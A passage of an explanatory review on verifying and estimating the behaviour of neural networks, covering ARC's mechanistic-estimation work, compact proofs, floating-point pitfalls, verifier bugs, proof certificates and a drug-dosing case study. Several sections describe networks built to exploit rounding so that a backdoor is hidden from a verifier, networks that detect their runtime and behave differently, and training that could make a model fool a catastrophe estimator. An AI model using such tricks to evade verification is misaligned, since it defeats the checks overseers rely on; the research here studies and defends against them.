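That estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the probability of failure would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. One can prove only that the failure is no more likely than one in a million, given the three probabilities alone.

A compact proof that misses some structure therefore still gives a true bound, though a weaker one, while an estimate that misses structure may be too high or too low, with no sign of the error. ARC hopes to make conclusions robust by searching thoroughly for structure, but it has no certificate that a search has found all of it.

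This matters more if developers train against the estimate. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe and training the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Training could also lower the estimate by producing a model for which the estimate is wrong, so the plan needs an estimator that is robust to this pressure. A valid proof would not have this problem, though it could still prove the wrong property.

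### Finding the second-largest number

In January 2026, ARC published a set of very small trained networks as a test for anyone who wants to understand models completely. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* discusses three that read a list of numbers and have to give the position of the second largest. Each keeps a hidden state h, which starts at zero. For each new number x, it computes

h ← ReLU(Wh + wx),

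and after the last number it multiplies h by another matrix to get one logit per position. The inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in list | Accuracy | Accuracy of a hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 hidden neurons |

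The hand-built **10-parameter** network finds the second largest of two numbers, which is the smaller one. Its two neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀) after the first number, and ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁) after the second. The logits are x₁ − x₀ for the first position and x₀ − x₁ for the second, so the network always picks the smaller number.

The trained network does nearly the same. The second logit minus the first should be positive exactly when x₀ is larger than x₁. This difference is linear on each of six regions, which meet at the origin, and in every region it has the form

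a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with a₀ and a₁ both positive.

In four regions, comparing a₀ with a₁ is enough to prove that the sign is always right. The other two regions contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes. There, the coefficients agree to about one part in 2,048, so the network changes its answer along a line tilted slightly from x₀ = x₁.

The tilt is about 1/4,096 of a radian on each side of the origin, or 1/2,048 in total. A full circle is 2π radians, and the inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2,048 ≈ 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to get as close.

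ARC counts about 40 bits in the explanation: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons in the first four regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network. Here an estimate and a proof are almost the same thing, because calculating the coefficients exactly would give the exact error rate, up to rounding.

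**32 parameters.** Each additional input number acts like another layer, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases for this network. The resulting estimates roughly match sampling, and ARC believes it more or less understands the network, though it is less sure about it than about the smaller one.

**432 parameters.** In the largest of the three, going through the regions is no longer practical, so ARC looked for neurons with recognisable roles. Neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far, or zero if all have been negative. If their values are n₂ and n₄, the next values are approximately

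n₂ ← ReLU(n₂ + n₄) and n₄ ← ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄).

Before x arrives, n₂ + n₄ is the maximum so far. Neuron 2 then stores this old maximum, and neuron 4 stores the amount by which x exceeds it, so their sum becomes the new maximum. For example, if the list starts with 1 and 3, the neurons hold 0 and 1 after the first number, then 1 and 2 after the second.

Neurons 1 and 6 combine these values to calculate the maximum with one recent number left out, minus the latest number. Such leave-one-out maxima are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest. The hand-built network calculates all ten.

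The trained network has only 16 hidden neurons, too few to work exactly like the hand-built one, and ARC could not match most of them to neurons in that design. Eleven neurons remain unexplained, and most of these have many strong connections. ARC's formulas for the other five are approximate, and ARC did not account for the errors, which are larger for the more complicated neurons.

Nobody at ARC could deduce the 95.3% from the weights as accurately as sampling can measure it. Sampling is hard to beat here because ten thousand random lists give a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points and take about 29 million multiplications, which a laptop can do almost instantly. ARC said that matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough.

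Replies to the post explained more of the network's behaviour. One reader found a formula that closely fits four of the neurons, using the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another recorded which neurons stay active after a large input, which makes the later steps linear. These descriptions come largely from watching the network run, whereas a mechanistic estimate would require deducing the same regularities from the weights.

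### Progress on random networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has had more success with untrained networks. In May 2026, its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a method for estimating a random ReLU network's average output. The method carries a statistical summary of the activations from layer to layer, starting with a normal distribution and tracking the main departures from it.

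On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling over computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it needed less than a hundredth of the computation. For some rare events, its relative error was below 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower than sampling could usefully measure. But the method relies on the weights being random. Training can make other departures from a normal distribution important, and the method would need a way to determine which ones to track.

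Depth is also a problem. In late May, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited others to improve the method, and noted that such estimates were still difficult even for tiny trained networks. The first full round used random networks with 32 layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. For the second round, which closed on 17 October, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to make ARC's type of method more competitive.

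*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, gives a reason. Each layer's error in the estimated averages carries over to the next almost undiminished, so the errors accumulate. The gain from one of ARC's methods fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32. Approximation errors can therefore compound even in estimates that do not assume the worst case. The survey does not cover the methods at the top of the leaderboard, because those teams had published nothing.

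ARC had also conjectured that mechanistic estimators can always do strictly better than sampling. With N samples, the expected squared error is proportional to 1/N, so its sum over all N is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always keeps the corresponding sum finite. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related conjecture. The counterexample, which they checked in Lean, makes the main conjecture very likely false.

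The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that an estimator do as well as sampling, and Hilton and colleagues regard it as only a small setback for the principle. The larger loss is a formal replacement for "mechanistic", which has no precise definition. They had hoped to use the requirement to beat sampling instead, since a program could search for estimators that meet it.

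### The case for keeping proof

Gross told AXRP that he wanted proofs not only to grade interpretations but also because they have to cover edge cases that sampling may miss. The largest-of-four proofs bound accuracy, but the same programs could give more weight to dangerous inputs or show that no input fails, though the bounds might then be much worse.

Gross agrees with ARC that randomness is the main difficulty, but had not found a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up. If noise makes it hard to prove things about a network, one can change the network. The first step would be to fine-tune it to remove noise that has no function. This would not remove noise that comes from other circuits, because their signals are useful elsewhere. For these signals, Gross suggests replacing random arrangements with systematic ones.

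Many features can share a space because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Proving how much such vectors overlap generally requires comparing every pair. Two teams in ARC's contest used a systematic set of 33,024 vectors in 256 dimensions, though they used it to choose test inputs, not to store features. The vectors form 129 groups. Any two in the same group are perpendicular, and any two from different groups have an overlap of exactly 1/16 in absolute value. The construction guarantees these overlaps, so there is no need to check all 545 million pairs.

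There is already evidence that changing a network can make proofs easier. Training for certification sped up exact verification almost fortyfold for one architecture, and Hara and Watanabe used rounding to obtain proofs for graphs of every size. The limitation is that a proof about a changed network, such as Somani's rebuilt circuit, applies to the new model and not to the mechanism training originally produced. Such a proof is acceptable to someone who wants a safe component, but it doesn't establish what an existing model will do.

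The experiments so far do not settle the dispute, because neither approach has worked on a large trained network. Size alone does not determine how hard a model is to analyse, since the largest-of-four transformers have 8,320 parameters, about 19 times as many as the network that ARC could not explain. The two approaches also have different standards. A proven lower bound of 95.3% on accuracy would be a poor estimate for models that are right 99.92% of the time.

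### When AI systems write the proofs

AI systems now find and formalise proofs that people could not. Willison (2026) describes ten results in mathematics and computer science that OpenAI released with Lean formalisations. The problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and each solution cost less than $2,000 in tokens.

This reduces the work of finding a proof. Gross's measure of compactness includes only the time needed to check the proof, not the work of finding it or the months a researcher spends studying a network. If a short proof exists but takes great ingenuity to find, better AI systems may find it. GPT-6 Astra has already written the proofs in *Differentiable Exact Learning*.

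Some true properties of ReLU networks probably have only very long proofs, however ingenious the prover. Verifying these networks is coNP-complete, so if every true property had a proof whose length grew only polynomially with the size of the problem, NP would equal coNP, which computer scientists generally consider unlikely. This concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be easier, but ARC argues that noise makes them hard in much the same way. Solving a famous problem about randomness would not necessarily help, because each network has its own weights and noise.

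Nobody knows the shortest proof for any of the larger models in these experiments. AI systems could probably find more inequalities like the mean+diff trick, and could also search for changes to a network that make a short proof possible.

Hilton and colleagues now put more effort into conceptual work because they had spent about a person-year on their refuted conjecture, a formal problem of the kind that AI systems would predictably soon be able to solve. Mechanistic estimates still need some conceptual work before an AI system can search for them automatically. Compact proofs already have a formal target, because a program can measure a proof's length and the bound it gives.

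## What a certificate rests on: arithmetic, solvers and proof checkers

If AI systems write more of these proofs, people will depend more on the software that checks them. A verifier's answer concerns a mathematical model of a network. To conclude that the program on a computer behaves as specified, one also has to assume that:

- rounding in the running network does not change its output enough to matter;
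- the verifier has no bug, and makes no rounding error of its own, that affects the answer;
- the file given to the verifier describes the same computation as the program that runs.

### Rounding in the running network

Most proofs treat weights and activations as real numbers, but computers store them in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, so just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 it can represent only even whole numbers, and adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again.

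Let K = 2²⁴ and consider this network for inputs between 0 and 1:

m(x, y) = ReLU(ReLU(x − y + K) − K) + y.

In exact arithmetic, x − y + K is always positive, so the inner ReLU leaves it unchanged and the two Ks cancel. The network then computes ReLU(x − y) + y, which is exactly the maximum of x and y, and a verifier that uses real arithmetic could prove this. In single precision, x − y + K never rounds above K, so the outer ReLU always returns 0 and the network always returns y. At (1, 0), it returns 0 instead of 1. In double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, the same network is accurate to within a few billionths.

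Trained networks rarely contain a number like K, and ordinary rounding errors are small. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for defining and verifying neural networks in the proof assistant Lean. For networks with one hidden layer, it bounds the total error by the sum of three parts: the error of the real-number network, the effect of storing rounded weights, and the rounding during the run. For g, the first part is 0.02. Single precision stores 0.98 as about 0.98000002, and the few roundings in one run add less than a millionth. The total is well below the tolerance of 0.05, so the proof about g also holds for the running network. A specification that requires exact agreement on real-valued outputs has no tolerance for these errors.

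Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to find counterexamples to a complete verifier's robustness claims. Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks that exploit rounding much as m does, and used them to hide a backdoor from the verifier. They defended against this by changing the weights very slightly. Changing one of the Ks in m by a ten-millionth would shift the result by more than 1 even in exact arithmetic, so the verifier would no longer prove the network correct.

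A verifier can ensure that its bounds contain the exact real-number output by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity prove that these bounds may still miss the output of the deployed network. For m at (1, 0), a verifier working in double precision can give correct bounds very close to 1, while the network running in single precision returns 0.

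Their adversarial networks detect the precision or the order of operations used by the machine they run on. For example, K + 1 + 1 is K in single precision if the computer adds from left to right, but K + 2 if it adds the two ones first. Subtracting K then gives 0 or 2, and the rest of the network can behave differently in each case. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Covering every possible order would take much more computation, and on a GPU the order of a long sum may vary from run to run.

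Rounding also causes disputes about counterexamples. During the 2025 verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues discovered that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and not on another. They scored the tools twice, first with an exact check of each counterexample and then with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. These are the numbers of incorrect results, including missing counterexamples:

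| Tool | Exact check | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

For every tool, the increase equals the number of its claimed proofs that the looser rule overturned. Most of these proofs came from SobolBox, but it works by sampling, and its developer describes its claims that a property holds as unsound.

A proof can be correct even if a counterexample overturned it. Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance changes the problem, so a proof of the original property and a counterexample to the relaxed one can both be correct. In 2026, a counterexample could refute another tool's proof only if it met the specification exactly when the organisers ran the network in a fixed reference program. If the output missed by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got its points, but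 other tools' proofs were not refuted. The reference program also rounds, so the verdict on a borderline case can still depend on which program the organisers choose.

### Bugs in verifiers

Some false proofs come from programming errors. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported every property in the vision transformer benchmark as proved. These results turned out to be unsound because of a problem with how Marabou used an external solver. No participant had found a counterexample to any of these properties, so comparing the tools' answers could not have exposed the error.

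Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, addressed this by planting counterexamples. They trained 26 networks to give a wrong answer at chosen points and the right answer at any nearby point that a standard attack found. These two goals conflict, and training on one new attack point tended to undo the effect of earlier ones, so they trained on points from several recent rounds at once. They also kept the margin of the wrong answer small, because a large margin made the planted point easier to find. Finally, they discarded every planted counterexample that a stronger attack could find.

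This left 206 hidden counterexamples, and any claim to have proved a property that one of them violates is false. The benchmark also includes ordinary problems, so developers cannot assume that every property fails. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three of the best-known verifiers.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A benchmark can reveal bugs in a verifier but cannot rule them out, so another approach is to require evidence for each answer. If a property is violated, the evidence is a counterexample, and if it holds, the solver has to prove that the constraints describing a counterexample have no solution.

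For linear inequalities, this evidence can be a short list of numbers called a Farkas certificate. Take the query that asks whether g can be at least 0.05 too low, and suppose the neuron with input q = x − y is active. The constraints then imply

0.02x ≥ 0.05 and x ≤ 1.

Multiplying the second inequality by 0.02 gives 0.02x ≤ 0.02. Combining this with the first eliminates x and leaves 0.05 ≤ 0.02, which is false. The certificate is the pair of multipliers, 1 and 0.02. To check it, a program only has to multiply, add, and confirm that the variable cancels and the remaining inequality is false. The check does not depend on how the solver found the multipliers. By Farkas' lemma, suitable non-negative multipliers exist whenever a finite set of linear inequalities has no solution.

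A full proof for a ReLU network also has to cover the case splits. If s is the output of the other neuron, ReLU(0.98x − y), the whole proof for this query is:

| Case | Inequalities | Multipliers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| q inactive | −s ≥ 0.05; s ≥ 0 | 1, 1 | 0 ≥ 0.05 |
| q active | x − y − s ≥ 0.05; s ≥ 0.98x − y; x ≤ 1 | 1, 1, 0.02 | 0 ≥ 0.03 |

Marabou's proof production, which Isac and colleagues introduced in 2022, follows this pattern. The proof is a tree that branches wherever the solver split a neuron's behavior into cases, with a Farkas certificate at the end of every branch. The checker verifies each certificate and any bounds the solver deduced, and confirms that the cases cover every possibility.

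Such proofs can be long. Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits for its 41 proofs about distant intruders, so their proof trees would have had an average of about 37,000 branches each to check. But the checker can be far simpler than the solver, which makes it realistic to verify the checker. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have already verified a checker for Marabou's certificates in Imandra, an automated reasoning system. According to Kaulen and colleagues, a long-term goal of the competition is to require a proof with every claim that a property holds.

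### From the trained model to the verified one

A verifier usually reads an exported copy of a network, not the program that trains or runs it. Some export tools record only the operations in one run and so miss any branches that run didn't take. The meaning of an operation may also depend on the version of the file format. If the copy handles padding or an attention mask differently from the original, a valid proof about the copy may not hold for the original.

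TorchLean, the framework that George and colleagues built, addresses this by giving each network one definition in Lean. The same graph of operations serves for running the network, calculating gradients and proving bounds. They distinguish between what Lean has proved, what a program written in Lean checks case by case, and what users still have to assume:

| Component | Status |
|---|---|
| Translation from a program to the graph | Proved for a simple class of programs, not for all |
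| Gradients | Proved for exact arithmetic, if each operation's own derivative rule is correct |
| Interval bounds | Proved for the supported operations |
| CROWN bounds | Proved in part, with looser bounds for some other operations |
| Bounds from an external verifier | Checked |
| The external verifier's search | Not trusted |
| A model of single-precision arithmetic | Proved to match rounded real arithmetic, barring overflow and undefined values |
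| Actual processors and GPU code | Assumed to match the model |

An external tool such as α,β-CROWN can search for good bounds and export them with the slopes it used. The checker then recalculates each step's bounds from those of earlier steps. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid linear lower bound for a ReLU, so the checker can use the slopes without relying on the search that produced them. It accepts a claim that a neuron is always active or always inactive only if the interval bounds already show this.

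George and colleagues had not finished rebuilding α,β-CROWN's slope optimisation or branch-and-bound search in Lean, and the checker does not yet handle cutting planes. This limits what Lean can prove by itself. On 30 properties of handwritten-digit networks, interval bounds in Lean proved none and CROWN bounds proved six. An external α-CROWN program found bounds strong enough to prove 13, but these count as Lean results only after the checker confirms them.

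Even the six proofs in Lean used ordinary double-precision arithmetic for speed. Lean's kernel, the small core that checks its proofs, cannot check those calculations. TorchLean's model of single precision avoids this problem but is slow. One step in refining a neural controller took 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds with that model.

### Verifying part of a verifier

Davis and colleagues prove a result about the algorithm of the verifier VeRAPAk in advance, instead of checking each answer it gives. VeRAPAk passes boxes of inputs to another verifier and cuts any undecided box into smaller ones. If the cutting left out part of a box, VeRAPAk could report a property as proved without examining all the inputs.

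They modelled this procedure in Dafny and proved that the pieces lie inside the original box, overlap only at their edges, and have the same total volume as the original. For example, cutting each side of a 10 × 8 rectangle into four gives 16 pieces of 2.5 × 2. They also proved that the main loop stops. A box could be halved forever with real numbers, so their model limits the number of cuts for each box. They justify this limit by the finite precision of computers. The smallest positive single-precision number is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, so an interval of length 1 can be halved at most 149 times. The model has about 400 lines, roughly 100 of which describe the algorithm, and Dafny checks it in just over two minutes.

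The proof is about real numbers, but VeRAPAk is a Python program that rounds. In the published algorithm, each piece starts at the lower end of the interval plus a multiple of the piece's width, and ends one width later. Cutting the interval from −0.3 to 0.3 into six pieces this way in double precision gives a third piece that ends at about −1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ and a fourth that starts at 0. The numbers in between belong to neither piece, although the theorem rules out such gaps in exact arithmetic.

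Davis and colleagues ran 100,000 random tests on each function of the Python program and found no violations. The tests have to allow for rounding, and their tolerances are far larger than this gap. A gap this small would be harmless for nearly all networks, except those built to exploit rounding. The proof also assumes that a sorting function from the NumPy library works correctly and that the verifier plugged into VeRAPAk is sound.

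### A network inside a drug-dosing system

A proof about a network can be one step in a proof about a larger system. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to choose doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. They wanted to prove that the concentration in the blood never exceeds a safe limit L, however many doses the network gives.

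No network verifier could prove this directly, because it involves unlimited time and the nonlinear equations for how the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. Sirman and colleagues therefore looked for a simpler property of the network that would be enough. In their model, a dose D raises the concentration by at most kD, where k depends on the patient. If f(c) is the dose the network chooses at concentration c, the property is

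for all c between 0 and L: c + k·f(c) ≤ L.

For example, if L = 20, k = 0.01 and the current concentration is 15, the network may give at most 500 units. The condition is linear in the network's output, so Marabou can check it.

They completed the argument in the proof assistant Rocq. Doses are far enough apart for the effect of each to peak before the next, so what remains from earlier doses is already falling when a new one arrives. If the concentration is c then, it cannot rise above c + k·f(c) before the next dose, and by the property this bound is below L. Induction extends the argument to any number of doses.

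Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that Vehicle, the language they used for the specification, passes Marabou's result to Rocq as an axiom, without a certificate. Rocq therefore checks everything that follows from the network property but not the property itself. A bug in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation could invalidate the whole proof.

Marabou could not handle one kind of inequality in the translated query, and the researchers judged the automatic replacement unsound. They instead required the network to give a dose below a tiny threshold when the concentration is within 1% of the limit, and the proof counts such a dose as zero. The program that delivers the drug would also have to treat such a dose as zero.

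As stated, the theorem also omits any drug already in the blood when treatment begins, because its total concentration adds up only the doses that the network gives. A certificate would not reveal this omission. The same argument should still work if that drug is only being eliminated. The model of the body is deliberately simple, and nobody has evaluated how well the network treats patients.

### What the circuit proofs take for granted

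None of the circuit proofs so far removes all of these assumptions. Somani's final proof for the GPT-2-sized model comes closest to removing the need to trust the solver, because it reduces the circuit to arithmetic with exact fractions and leaves almost nothing to search. The circuit still rounds when it runs, but the proof's smallest certified radius of 0.0151 could help, because the answer stays the same under any smaller change to the entries of the final residual vector. If someone proved that rounding changes those entries by less than this, only the rounding in the last step would remain, but Somani's four checks do not include such a bound. Because there are only 1,280 prompts, one can also run the deployed program on all of them, which tests the export and the rounding together on that machine.

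Hadad and colleagues cannot do this because their regions contain infinitely many inputs. Their proofs of faithfulness depend on α,β-CROWN and its floating-point calculations, and SoundnessBench exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN and other verifiers. In the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues, an error in the pen-and-paper theorem or in the program that computes the bound could make the bound false.

Hara and Watanabe's circuits are the least sensitive to rounding because they reset every state to +1 or −1 after each step. Readers still have to trust the program that checks the proofs.
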